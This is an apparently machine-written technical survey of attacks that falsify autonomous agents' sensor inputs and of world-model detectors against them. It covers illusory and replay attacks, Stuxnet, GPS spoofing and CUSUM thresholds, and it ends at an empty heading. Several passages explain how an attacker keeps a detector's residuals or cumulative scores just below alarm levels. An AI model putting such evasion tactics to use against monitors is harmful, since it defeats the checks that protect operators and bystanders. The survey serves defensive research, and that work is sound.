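# Realism checks for autonomous agents: detecting and withstanding deceptive sensory inputs

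## How an agent's observations are falsified

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery drone or a program that sets the valves of a chemical plant, chooses its own actions based on what its sensors report. Because it has no other access to the world, a person who can falsify those reports can steer it without touching its motors or software. A *realism check* is any test of whether an agent's observations come from its real environment. The agent may compare its observations with a model of how that environment behaves, a sensor that the attacker cannot alter, the results of actions it takes as tests, or a human's judgement. The terms, like most of the research, come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

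### States, observations and policies

The delivery drone's *state* is its complete situation at one moment, including its position, speed, wind direction and remaining charge. Its *observation* is the part of the state that its sensors capture, such as a satellite navigation position and a camera image. The *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions such as climbing or turning. After each action, the drone receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome (plus one for a parcel on the right roof, minus one for a crash). An *episode* is one complete run, here a single flight.

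A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this arrangement mathematically. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent observes the state itself in an MDP, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only an observation that depends on the state, as when the drone has a position reading but no wind reading. It then usually does better by acting on its whole history of observations and actions than on the latest observation alone.

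### The attack loop

An *observation-space attack* changes what the agent observes while it is running and leaves the environment itself untouched. Each time step goes like this:

1. The environment is in some state s.
2. The attacker replaces the true observation of s with a false one, written ν(s).
3. The agent applies its usual policy to the false observation and takes action a.
4. The environment moves to its next state according to p(s′ | s, a), starting from the true s, and the loop begins again.

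The harm comes from the mismatch between steps 3 and 4. An action may be excellent for the reported situation but ruinous in the real one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They named the loop the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. An ordinary POMDP does not cover it because a POMDP's observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an attacker picks the worst error available.

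False observations can defeat an agent even when its policy contains no neural network, so the well-known sensitivity of networks to tiny input changes is only part of the problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid in which the policy was an exact table. The agent earned +1 at a target and −1 at each trap, and the attacker could only misreport its position by one cell. Without the attacker, the agent walked to the target. With the attacker, it entered a trap repeatedly, and its total reward fell without limit. The 2020 paper has a starker case with three states, where the best ordinary policy earned nothing under attack, while a policy that picked actions at random still earned something because it ignored its observations and so could not be misled by them.

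### Noise, faults and attacks

False readings also have innocent causes, and a check that cannot distinguish these from an attack will raise frequent false alarms. One cause is noise, the random error that makes the drone's satellite position vary by a few metres from one second to the next. Another is a fault, a breakdown such as a receiver freezing and repeating the same coordinates for a minute. The error from a fault may be large and lasting, but it is unintentional.

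A *perturbation attack* can change each observation by no more than a small fixed amount, called its *budget*. The change can be as small as ordinary noise, but the attacker chooses its direction at every step to do the most harm. A *replay attack* feeds the agent an old recording, such as a drone's sensor readings from yesterday's uneventful flight. The readings were genuine when recorded, but they do not respond when the drone turns.

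In an *illusory attack*, the false observations fit the environment's normal dynamics. If a drone banks left, the false position also curves left by the right amount, but along a route that the drone is not flying. *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, introduced the idea with the spelling "illusionary". In a *perfect* illusory attack, the observations have exactly the same statistics as they would without an attack.

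### Two benchmark attacks

Researchers who test a realism check usually want to know first how it does against two perturbation attacks.

The older attack is the minimum-norm perturbation (MNP). It adds a list of small numbers to the observation and keeps the list's overall size, or norm, as low as possible or below a budget B. The idea comes from image classification, where a small change to the pixels stood in for one people would not notice. Most MNP attacks on images exploit quirks of the network and leave the picture looking the same; making one object look like another would generally take a much larger change. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) sets the budget over a whole episode instead of a single step. Its attack weighs the size of each change against the future reward the victim would lose, as estimated by the victim's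 own network, so that the budget goes to the steps that matter most. Such an attack needs no training, but it needs access to the victim's internals.

The second benchmark is called the SA-MDP attack, after the framework, and its attacker is also a reinforcement learner. If the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim and its environment as one larger environment. The attacker's action is the false observation it sends, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the most harmful falsification within the budget. The attacker needs to observe only how the victim behaves, not how it works internally. In tests on simulated walking robots, Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest earlier attack made the robots fail and left them with less than a tenth of their normal reward, while the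 learned attacker made them run backwards.

The damage an attack does depends heavily on its budget. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested both benchmark attacks, MNP and SA-MDP, in *Illusory Attacks*, which develops the workshop paper's idea more fully. They used standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and scaled the observations by their largest absolute value. They scored each attack by how much it reduced the victim's reward, with 100 per cent roughly corresponding to the most damaging attack. At a budget of 0.2, MNP scored 97 per cent and SA-MDP scored 87 per cent. The MNP score covers only the pole task, because their version of MNP needs discrete actions.

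The same study also tested an alternative to detection: making the policy itself more tolerant of falsified observations. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations to mask small falsifications, improved results by 61 per cent on average at a budget of 0.05 and by 15 per cent at 0.2. The budget limits how much an attacker can change the observations, but it is an assumption made for the analysis, and a real attacker may exceed it. When the changes are large, an agent gains more from detecting them than from trying to tolerate them.

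### The lava gridworld

The workshop paper uses a very small example to show what an agent could notice. The world is a grid of two rows and three columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, facing right, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The bottom-right cell holds lava and gives a reward of −1, and the green goal cell directly above it gives +1. Each action has exactly one possible result. The agent has an accurate model of these rules but does not observe its reward.

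Without interference, the agent moves forward to the middle of the bottom row, turns up into the top row and continues to the goal.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained two attackers to lure the agent into the lava, rewarding both whenever the agent lost points. They also penalized the minimum-norm attacker for the size of each change, and it learned to succeed with one false observation. When the agent reached the middle of the bottom row, the attacker reported the middle of the top row, changing one coordinate by one. The goal is straight ahead from the reported position, so the agent moved forward, and from its true position that step took it into the lava. Before that step, the agent had moved one cell to the right from the bottom-left cell, but its record showed it arriving diagonally, one row up. No action in this world moves the agent diagonally, so an agent that compared the record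 with its model would have caught the attack before taking the fatal step.

The illusory attacker had a different penalty, which applied to any observation that the rules made impossible. It reported the agent's position as one row too high from the start and kept that error constant. The agent appeared to start in the top-left cell, move right along the top row and reach the goal, and each reported step followed correctly from the one before. The agent was actually moving along the bottom row, where the same actions took it into the same lava.

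The agent always started in the bottom-left cell, so an agent that also checked its starting position would have had grounds for suspicion at once. The second version of the experiment therefore draws the start at random from the two left-hand cells. When the agent started at the bottom, the attack worked as before. The need for consistency limited the attacker when the agent started at the top, because no sequence of believable false observations could bring it to the lava, and the attacker left the observations unchanged. A deterministic six-cell world is much simpler than the setting of a drone over a city, and the example does not show how often an attacker will find such an opening. It does show that a larger falsification is not necessarily easier to detect, since the illusory attacker falsified more observations than the minimum-norm attacker and was harder to catch.

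### Two documented cases

The best-known falsified readings outside simulators came from Stuxnet, the malicious program behind the sabotage of Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the analysis by the security company Symantec, describes two aims: to reprogram the small industrial computers that run the equipment, and to hide the changes from the operators. Stuxnet therefore combined an observation-space attack with direct interference in the machinery. It hid the changes by replaying earlier sensor readings. According to the control-systems analyst Langner's reconstruction in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the code placed itself between the electrical inputs and the legitimate control program, recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds, and played the recording in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. Communications of the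 ACM lists pressures and temperatures among the recorded data. The legitimate program and any automatic alarm that relied on it kept running on false inputs, and the control-room screens showed a plant in good order.

How much Stuxnet destroyed is less clear. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a major problem hit at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, sometime between November 2009 and late January 2010. But these centrifuges often broke anyway, at rates of up to ten per cent a year, so sabotage could be mistaken for ordinary failure.

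Satellite-navigation signals are already being falsified. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signal and leaves the receiver with no position, while spoofing supplies an imitation signal that makes the receiver compute a false position. Official counts tend to group the two together as "interference". Shukla's *GPS Jamming Explained* (2026) reports that India's government has confirmed 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, recorded 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024.

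Private trackers have more recent figures, some of which count spoofing separately. Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*, a Brazilian newspaper article that draws on BBC reporting, cites figures from the consultancy SkAI Data Services showing that 99 flights reported spoofing in the Persian Gulf in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after war broke out there. At sea, the shipping-intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation on 28 February. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) adds that some of these ships appeared to be at airports and others at a nuclear power plant.

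Most of this spoofing is not designed to be believable. In spring 2026, an aircraft carrying the British defence secretary near the Russian border broadcast a position 300 kilometres from where it had been seconds earlier, and then a speed of 11 kilometres an hour over a lake. This is a larger version of the diagonal jump in the lava world, and the simplest model of flight would be enough to detect it. The militaries responsible mostly want to throw off drones and missiles, and affect airliners and tankers incidentally. The navigation figures are therefore good evidence that outsiders can write to an important sensor channel thousands of times a month, but not that anyone has yet carried out an illusory attack on a vehicle in service.

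### What a designer has to settle first

No realism check works against every attacker, and the choice between them depends on a few facts about the threat. The most important is which channels the attacker can write to. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can deceive a rescue robot's cameras but cannot reach its internal accelerometers. Sensors that look independent may share a source, so a list of sensors is not enough to identify the exposed channels. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) explains that GPS on an airliner also feeds the clocks and the weather radar. One spoofed signal can therefore corrupt several instruments that a pilot might have hoped to check against each other.

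Attackers also differ in whether they can see the agent's actions. An attacker who can't see them can keep a false world consistent with them only as long as the agent behaves predictably. Stuxnet's loop repeated the same 21 seconds whatever the controller did. The attacker in the lava world received the agent's last action and last observation at every step, and the one in *Illusory Attacks* sees the entire history.

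Attackers also differ in how much they need to know about the environment's dynamics. The SA-MDP attacker doesn't need the environment's rules, since it learns from repeated runs what hurts the victim. An illusory attacker has to work out what the agent ought to observe next, so Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it has the environment's transition function. For a simulated pendulum, that function is software anyone can copy, but nobody has an exact one for a harbour or a street. The attacker may not need an exact function, though, only one as good as the defender's.

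An agent can't always rely on its reward to detect falsified observations. If it receives its true reward, it can tell that something is wrong when it seems to reach the goal but gets no point. An earlier detector by Havens and colleagues (2018) uses this kind of check, comparing the reward received with the reward expected. But deployed agents often receive no reward, or compute it from the same observations that the attacker controls. Even where a true reward exists, it may arrive only after a crash.

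Finally, the agent needs a *contingency action* to take after an alarm, such as stopping, switching sensors or calling a human. Franzmeyer and colleagues scored every detected attack as a complete failure for the attacker, but they acknowledge that real agents may not have the options this assumes. Pilots who lose trust in GPS can fall back on inertial navigation and ground transmitters, and a warehouse robot can usually stand still. But if a drone is flying over a crowd and satellite navigation is its only source of position, it gains little from learning that the position is false.

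## Checking observations against a learned model of the environment

The agent in the lava world could have caught the minimum-norm attack because it had the exact rules of its grid. Nobody has exact rules for a drone in gusty wind, but its designer can record its normal flights and use them to train a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. The realism check then compares each new observation with the model's prediction.

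### The procedure

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, set out a standard version. ("Out-of-distribution" describes data unlike those a system learned from.) For the delivery drone, it goes like this:

1. The designer records many flights without an attacker and stores each step as an observation, the action the drone took and the observation that followed.
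2. The designer sets some of these steps aside and trains a neural network f on the rest, so that f(o, a) comes as close as possible to the observation that followed o and a.
3. The designer runs the network on the steps set aside, looks at the size of its errors and chooses a threshold for what counts as abnormal.
4. In flight, the network predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action.
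5. The drone acts, receives the next observation and computes the *residual*, the difference between the observation predicted and the one received.
6. A formula turns the residual into a single score, such as the average squared error over all the sensor readings. If the score is above the threshold, the check marks the step as abnormal.

The designer needs no examples of attacks, so the check isn't tied to one attack method. But the recordings have to be clean and cover the situations the drone will meet.

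A little algebra explains why a falsified reading usually leaves a residual. Suppose the model is perfect, the environment has no randomness, and the attacker adds an error φₜ to the true state at time t. The model predicts from the false state while the drone moves from the true one. If the errors are small, the size of the residual is approximately that of

φₜ₊₁ − J φₜ

where J is a matrix that describes how a small difference in the current state carries over to the next. The residual disappears only if each new error is what the previous error would have turned into by itself. A perturbation attack chooses its errors for the harm they do, so they rarely fit together this way. If the attacker reports the drone five metres too far east and then five metres too far west, the residual is about ten metres, twice the size of either error.

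A constant position error is much harder to detect. A drone flies the same way five metres further east, so the residual appears only when the error begins. The illusory attacker in the lava world exploited this.

### From residuals to likelihoods

A residual of three metres means little in a storm and a lot in still air. A model can take this into account by predicting a probability distribution instead of a single value. Haider and colleagues use a normal distribution, for which the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every sensor reading. The score of a reading o is then its negative log-probability:

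(o − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ² + constant

The first term is the squared residual, scaled by the variation the model predicts. A three-metre residual adds 0.5 to the score when σ is three metres and 18 when σ is half a metre. If σ never changes, the formula ranks steps in the same order as the squared residual, so the plain residual check is a special case of the likelihood check.

A likelihood check can also cover a whole flight. In an MDP, the probability of a history is the probability of the first observation multiplied by the probability of each later observation given the one before it and the action taken. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The probabilities of the agent's own actions are also factors, but they are the same with and without an attacker, so they cancel out when the two cases are compared. A one-step residual ignores the first observation, but checking its probability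 would have exposed the illusory attacker's opening report in the first version of the lava world.

A low probability isn't enough to show an attack, since any particular long flight is improbable. The best test compares the probability of the history without an attack to its probability under attack. By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, no other test catches more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Franzmeyer and colleagues base their theory of detectability on this test. However, a defender seldom knows how the attacker's observations are distributed, and a 2023 preprint of *Illusory Attacks* reduced the comparison to a threshold on the residual.

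The preprint uses a six-state environment to show an attack that this simplification misses. The attacked process always goes to state E if it passed through B earlier, and to F if it passed through C. Each individual transition still occurs with its normal probability, so adding up one-step scores does not reveal the attack. To detect it, the agent would have to remember earlier steps and notice, over many episodes, that B and E always occur together.

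### Choices in building the model

The designer also has to decide how far ahead to predict. Haider and colleagues chose one step because learned models are accurate over short horizons but much less accurate over long ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) instead used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and monitored the errors in its *autoregressive* predictions, which are fed back in as inputs for later predictions.

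Longer predictions can expose slow falsification. If an attacker shifts the drone's reported position by half a metre every second, each one-step residual is too small to distinguish from ordinary satellite navigation noise. After a minute the reported position is 30 metres off, and a model predicting from the last trusted reading could reveal the error. But the model's own errors also build up during that minute, and in gusty wind they may well exceed 30 metres.

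A pixel-by-pixel residual between predicted and observed camera images can be large for harmless reasons, such as a passing cloud, because most pixels have no bearing on what the agent should do. The check can instead compare compressed descriptions of the images. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) bases its score on the mismatch between the states an agent's world model predicts and those the agent observes. Another option is to extract objects and their positions first and predict only those. Object motion is easier to model, but the check then depends on the software that finds the objects, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

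Written physical rules can replace the learned model. A rule that caps an airliner's speed needs no training data and is enough to catch a crude jump like the one near the Russian border, but it accepts any false path slow enough for an airliner to fly. A learned model can set much tighter limits on what should follow a particular action, as long as the situation resembles its training data.

### Predicting video frames

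One of the first model-based detectors for reinforcement learning was tested on video games. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame from previous frames and actions. To avoid the problem of comparing pixels, they gave the predicted and received frames to the agent's policy, compared the resulting action probabilities, and treated a large difference as an attack. A falsification that barely changes these probabilities therefore gets a low score. This is sensible for preventing bad actions, but less so for detecting that someone has access to the camera.

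They tested five Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded a million frames per game to train the predictor. During recording, the agent chose a random action 30 per cent of the time, which gave the predictor examples of moves a well-trained player rarely makes. They then attacked half of all time steps with three standard methods for making small, nearly invisible changes to images.

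The detector outperformed three methods designed for single images in all five games. Lin and colleagues plotted precision (the share of alarms that were correct) against recall (the share of attacks caught). They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, because including failed attacks could make a detector look better than it was. The detector's score also stayed informative during attacks lasting 200 consecutive frames, even though the predictor was by then working from falsified frames.

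The agent also used the predicted frame to choose its actions. When the detector raised an alarm, the agent acted on the prediction instead of the camera image, and it kept most of its performance even when a large share of the steps were under attack. Few detectors provide a replacement for the observation they reject. But predictions built on earlier predictions get worse over time, so this method is suited to short attacks rather than long ones.

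Lin and colleagues tested how much the quality of the model mattered by saving copies of the Pong predictor at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations. The more accurate copies detected attacks better. Lin and colleagues concluded that the method suits games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, where it is possible to train an accurate predictor, and that an open street would be much harder.

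### Predicting a distribution

Haider and colleagues' detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), accounts for two sources of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the environment, such as gusts of wind, which each network represents by the variance it outputs. The second is a lack of training data. To account for it, PEDM trains five networks from different starting points and on different random selections of the recorded steps. The five should agree where data were plentiful but tend to diverge where data were scarce.

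At each step, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and measures how far each lies from the observation that arrives. It then combines the 1,000 errors into one score, and how it combines them affects its sensitivity. In an unfamiliar situation, the possible states are widely scattered and some will probably land near the truth by chance, so a score based on the smallest error will stay low, while one based on the largest error will raise an alarm.

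The tests used four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), making a robot run (HalfCheetah) and controlling each of two robot arms. At a random moment in each episode, Haider and colleagues changed the environment, for example by applying an unexpected force to a robot arm, and kept the change until the episode ended. PEDM outperformed detectors borrowed from related fields.

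They built PEDM to detect changes in the world, however, not false reports about it. They explicitly treat sensor noise as a separate and better understood problem, and they criticise Danesh and Fern for creating abnormal cases only by adding noise to observations. PEDM can still catch an attacker because it looks for observations that do not follow from the last one, which can result from either false sensor data or a change in the laws of motion. For the same reason, the agent can't tell from a high score whether the sensor or the world has changed.

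### Results against perturbation attacks

Checking observations against a learned model can take very little computation. The detector in Franzmeyer and colleagues' 2023 preprint uses a world model with two hidden layers of 10 units each, which almost any processor could run. They set the detector to raise a false alarm in about 3 per cent of unattacked episodes and tested it on four simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, CartPole, HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopping robot. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the detector raised an alarm, both under the learned SA-MDP attack at two budgets and without an attack.

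| Task | SA-MDP, budget 0.05 | SA-MDP, budget 0.2 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.2 | 97.7 | 3.2 |
| CartPole | 94.1 | 99.7 | 3.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 94.8 | 97.1 | 3.1 |
| Hopper | 96.8 | 95.6 | 3.4 |

Quadrupling the budget made little difference. Motion in these physics simulators is very regular, and even the smaller falsification was apparently well above the model's normal error. Falsifications would be harder to detect with a real position sensor whose readings drift by a few metres, so these figures are probably close to the best this kind of check can achieve.

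The detector caught the minimum-norm attack on CartPole just as well, in 96.0 per cent of episodes at the small budget and 95.2 per cent at the large one. At the small budget that attack was almost harmless, since the victim still earned 485 of a possible 500 points. An alarm from a world model therefore shows that the observations don't fit the model, but not how much damage they are doing. If a drone made an emergency landing at every alarm, the landing could do more harm than the attack.

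The preprint also combined detection with *adversarial training*, in which the victim learns its policy while an attacker interferes. The detector caught SA-MDP attacks on these hardened victims in 92.2 to 96.4 per cent of episodes, so a designer can combine a more tolerant policy with a working detector.

In the published version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced the small network with PEDM. They kept the false-alarm rate at 3 per cent per episode and accumulated PEDM's scores across steps to reach one decision. This version caught 76 to 100 per cent of the benchmark attacks, depending on the budget and the environment. When detected episodes were counted as failed attacks, the benchmark attacks had almost no effect.

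None of the attacks in these tests accounted for the detector, so the SA-MDP attacker faced no penalty for sending observations that broke the laws of motion. The results are strong evidence that the detector works against such attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues developed the illusory attack to show what happens when the attacker accounts for a detector.

### Detectors since 2024

Newer work has reduced the computation that detectors need and made their evaluation stricter. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) introduced test scenarios in which disturbances are correlated over time. Their detector, DEXTER, doesn't use a world model. It calculates statistical features from the recent history of each sensor reading and applies a standard outlier detection method to them.

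*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) simplified this further by using only two statistics, the average of the observations over an episode and their similarity to a summary of the training data. It needed about 600 times less computation than strong earlier detectors and was about five percentage points more accurate on average. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly show up in simple statistics.

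That conclusion holds for anomalies that nobody designed to be hidden. A replay attack would pass both of DEEDEE's tests, because its averages match those of a normal run and it closely resembles the training data. A model that accounts for the agent's actions is more likely to detect the attack, because a replayed pressure reading doesn't respond when the controller opens a valve.

The most thorough comparison so far is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). It tested 15 detectors, including PEDM and two versions of DEXTER, in six simulated environments, from a lunar lander to a humanoid robot, with ten separately trained policies in each. The tests covered disturbances including corrupted observations, faulty actuators and changed dynamics.

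Their own detector, ACTI, trains two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current one, and the reverse model predicts the current state from the next. ACTI compares how well the two models account for each step, measures how far the result is from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages over the last 20 steps. It scored 0.958, the highest of the 15 detectors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of disturbed from normal steps.

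Mittag and colleagues then removed the detector's parts one at a time. The reverse model, the original idea behind the detector, brought no measurable benefit, and a version with only the forward model detected disturbances sooner. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the score by 0.040, adjusting for the point in the episode raised it by 0.009, and including the agent's actions raised it by 0.010. They now recommend the forward-only version, which amounts to the ordinary likelihood check with careful calibration and averaging.

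The model should include the agent's actions, even though Mittag and colleagues found only a small gain from doing so. They tested on injected faults and disturbances, most of which can probably also be detected from the sequence of states alone. When an attacker replays a recording, a mismatch between the agent's actions and its observations may be the only evidence.

ACTI also scores a step in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, PEDM's scoring takes only about 1 per cent of each step, so the difference matters mainly on very small processors. False alarms are a bigger concern. When ACTI was set to catch 95 per cent of disturbed steps, it also flagged 12.8 per cent of normal ones. No operator could respond to an alarm on every eighth step, so practical systems accumulate scores before raising one.

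### Scores that rise by themselves

The same study found a flaw in how researchers often test these detectors. A model's prediction error tends to rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. For instance, a robot's motion becomes harder to predict as it approaches and touches the ground. Many tests introduce a disturbance partway through an episode and compare the scores before and after, so a detector can appear to work only because later steps have higher scores.

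To remove this effect, Mittag and colleagues pair every disturbed episode with an undisturbed one that has the same random seed, and compare the two at the same time step. In their earlier benchmark, this lowered one detector's score from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. In the newer study, eight of the 15 detectors reported disturbances in episodes that had none.

Haider and colleagues' original tests compared earlier and later steps of the same episodes, so some of PEDM's reported accuracy may come from this drift. However, they randomized when the disturbance started, which should weaken the effect. Drift is less of a concern for Franzmeyer and colleagues' results because they set their alarm using complete unattacked episodes, in which the scores would drift just as much.

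### Scenes and motion in vehicles and robots

A designer can apply the same comparison to a vehicle's own motion or to the objects around it. A *control-invariant monitor* checks the vehicle's motion. It calculates how the vehicle should move, given its mass, other physical properties and the commands sent to the motors and steering, and compares the result with the sensor readings. For example, it can detect a mismatch when a drone's navigation receiver reports a steep climb while its motors are holding it level. The monitor needs far less data than a learned model of the surroundings, because a drone's physics is much simpler than a city's. But it has to tolerate deviations caused by weather, so it may not distinguish a slowly falsified position from the effect of a strong side wind.

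*Spatio-temporal consistency* checks follow objects from one frame to the next. A car should not change into a pedestrian, jump sideways or suddenly appear in the middle of an empty road. These checks are meant to catch errors that are invisible in a single image. To evade them, an attacker has to make the false object behave realistically for as long as it is in view.

A *phantom object* is a picture, such as a projection of a person on the road surface, that a vehicle misidentifies as a real object. The camera records the scene correctly, so checking its wiring or software would find nothing wrong. A detector can look for physical differences between a flat picture and a real object. A projected person has no depth, may be brighter than the surroundings, and lies flat on the asphalt instead of rising above it. A projected film of a walking person might pass a motion check and still fail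 a depth check.

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, modelled the normal transitions of a training environment to detect subtle changes in dynamics. They report encouraging results with few false alarms in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, but describe the evaluation as preliminary. A simulator also has a limited range of streets and weather, and Lin and colleagues expected the variety of real ones to cause trouble.

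### Genuine situations the model has not seen

A drone carrying a heavier parcel than any in its training flights will climb more slowly than its model predicts, so the check will raise an alarm even though the sensor readings are accurate. More generally, Mittag and colleagues write that a large residual may come from an abnormal event, but also from a situation with several equally normal outcomes, a model that is too small, or an action whose effects are hard to learn.

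A model that makes a single prediction works poorly when several outcomes are possible. If a ball can bounce left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error is in the middle, where the ball never goes, so the residual is large every time. A model with one normal distribution can only cover both outcomes by widening it, which also makes the check more likely to accept an attacker's false readings.

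One remedy is to separate unfamiliar states from changed dynamics. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant and colleagues (2025) define an abnormal step by a shift in the probability of the next state given the current state and action. They model that probability with a neural network and add *conformal prediction*, which uses clean data to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Such guarantees generally require new clean data to resemble the old. A drone that moves from a calm valley to a windy coast would need new recordings for the guarantee to be meaningful.

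The opposite error can occur when something moves an agent into an unfamiliar region where every step remains predictable, because all the residuals stay small. For this case, Mittag and colleagues tested a second score that measures how unusual the combination of state and action is, but adding it to ACTI did not noticeably improve the results. Such a score would also do little against an attacker who reports only familiar places.

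### Attacks on the world model

The detector's model is usually a neural network too, and an attacker can target it. Lin and colleagues assumed that a change crafted to mislead the policy would have little effect on the frame predictor. They tested only attackers who knew the policy but not the defence, and called defence against an adaptive attacker an open problem.

They considered two things such an attacker might try. The attacker could start falsifying frames earlier, so that the predictor's inputs were already corrupted when the real attack began. They thought this would help the defender, since more falsified frames give more chances of detection. The attacker could also design frames that make the predictor itself output a misleading frame, so that both images shown to the policy lead to the same wrong action. In 2017 they knew of no frame predictor that could produce such an image.

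The more recent *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that reassurance. It studies agents that use a world model to choose their actions. Its Latent Space Attack changes only the output of the perception module, which compresses an observation into the model's internal description, and does not need access to the whole system. Its Temporal Enhancement Attack optimises a falsification across several frames, using the model's memory so that a change in one frame influences later decisions. This is close to the corrupted history that Lin and colleagues had in mind.

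These attacks targeted agents' decisions, and the published abstract mentions no test against a detector, so it is unclear how well they would suppress a residual. They are still a reason for caution about designs that use one world model for acting and checking, as the 2023 novelty-detection method does. If the check compares internal descriptions, the description of the received observation also comes from the perception module. An attacker who controls that module's output can move that description towards the prediction and mislead the policy at the same time.

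A separately trained detector with its own perception module makes this harder, because the same false image has to work on two different networks. It requires more training and computing time, though DEEDEE and the tiny network in the 2023 preprint suggest that the added computing time can be small. The separation doesn't help against false observations that actually follow the environment's dynamics, because they don't rely on weaknesses in either network.

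## Setting the alarm threshold and counting its costs

A detector that checks observations against a world model produces a score at every step, and the agent needs a rule for turning those scores into alarms. The drone will keep landing for no reason if the rule is too sensitive, but an attacker will have more time to do harm if it is too lax.

### The single-step threshold

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever one score exceeds a fixed threshold. The designer sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal steps trigger an alarm. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the threshold directly. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) shows this for industrial control systems. For a single sensor reading, a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 steps requires a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations.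 If the drone's position residual has a standard deviation of three metres, the check ignores every residual below about 12 metres.

An attacker who knows this can report a position 11 metres from the predicted one at every step. Ten such residuals in a row would almost never occur by chance, but the rule checks each step separately and raises no alarm.

A single-step threshold makes more sense in a deterministic simulator, where one impossible transition proves that something is wrong. This is why Franzmeyer and colleagues could use such a threshold in their 2023 preprint.

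### The cumulative sum

The usual way to accumulate evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each new score z:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − b)

The rule subtracts the *bias* b at every step to allow for normal error. Scores above b raise the total S and scores below b lower it, but never below zero, so low scores during a long normal flight cannot offset high scores during a later attack. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold τ, then resets S to zero.

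With b = 0.5 and τ = 0.8, five scores could develop like this:

| Step | Score z | Previous S + z − b | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 (alarm) |

A single-step threshold of 1 would not have raised an alarm at any of the five steps. CUSUM raises the alarm at the fifth step, even though that step's score is lower than the two before it, because three high scores in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them.

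An attacker can evade this rule by holding every score at exactly 0.5. Each step then adds 0.5 to S and subtracts 0.5, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists other ways to combine scores, including sums over a moving window and weighted averages in which older scores gradually lose influence. ACTI's average over the last 20 steps uses a moving window. *SafeDream* (2026) instead uses CUSUM to detect users who gradually coax a language model into breaking its safety rules. According to the paper, Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest possible detection delay for a given false-alarm rate.

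The proof applies when z is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under attack divided by its probability without one. A defender can seldom calculate this ratio. Murguia and Ruths warn that a detector designed around one assumed kind of attack may miss others, so they accumulate squared residuals instead, which the proof's guarantee does not cover.

### Choosing the bias and the threshold

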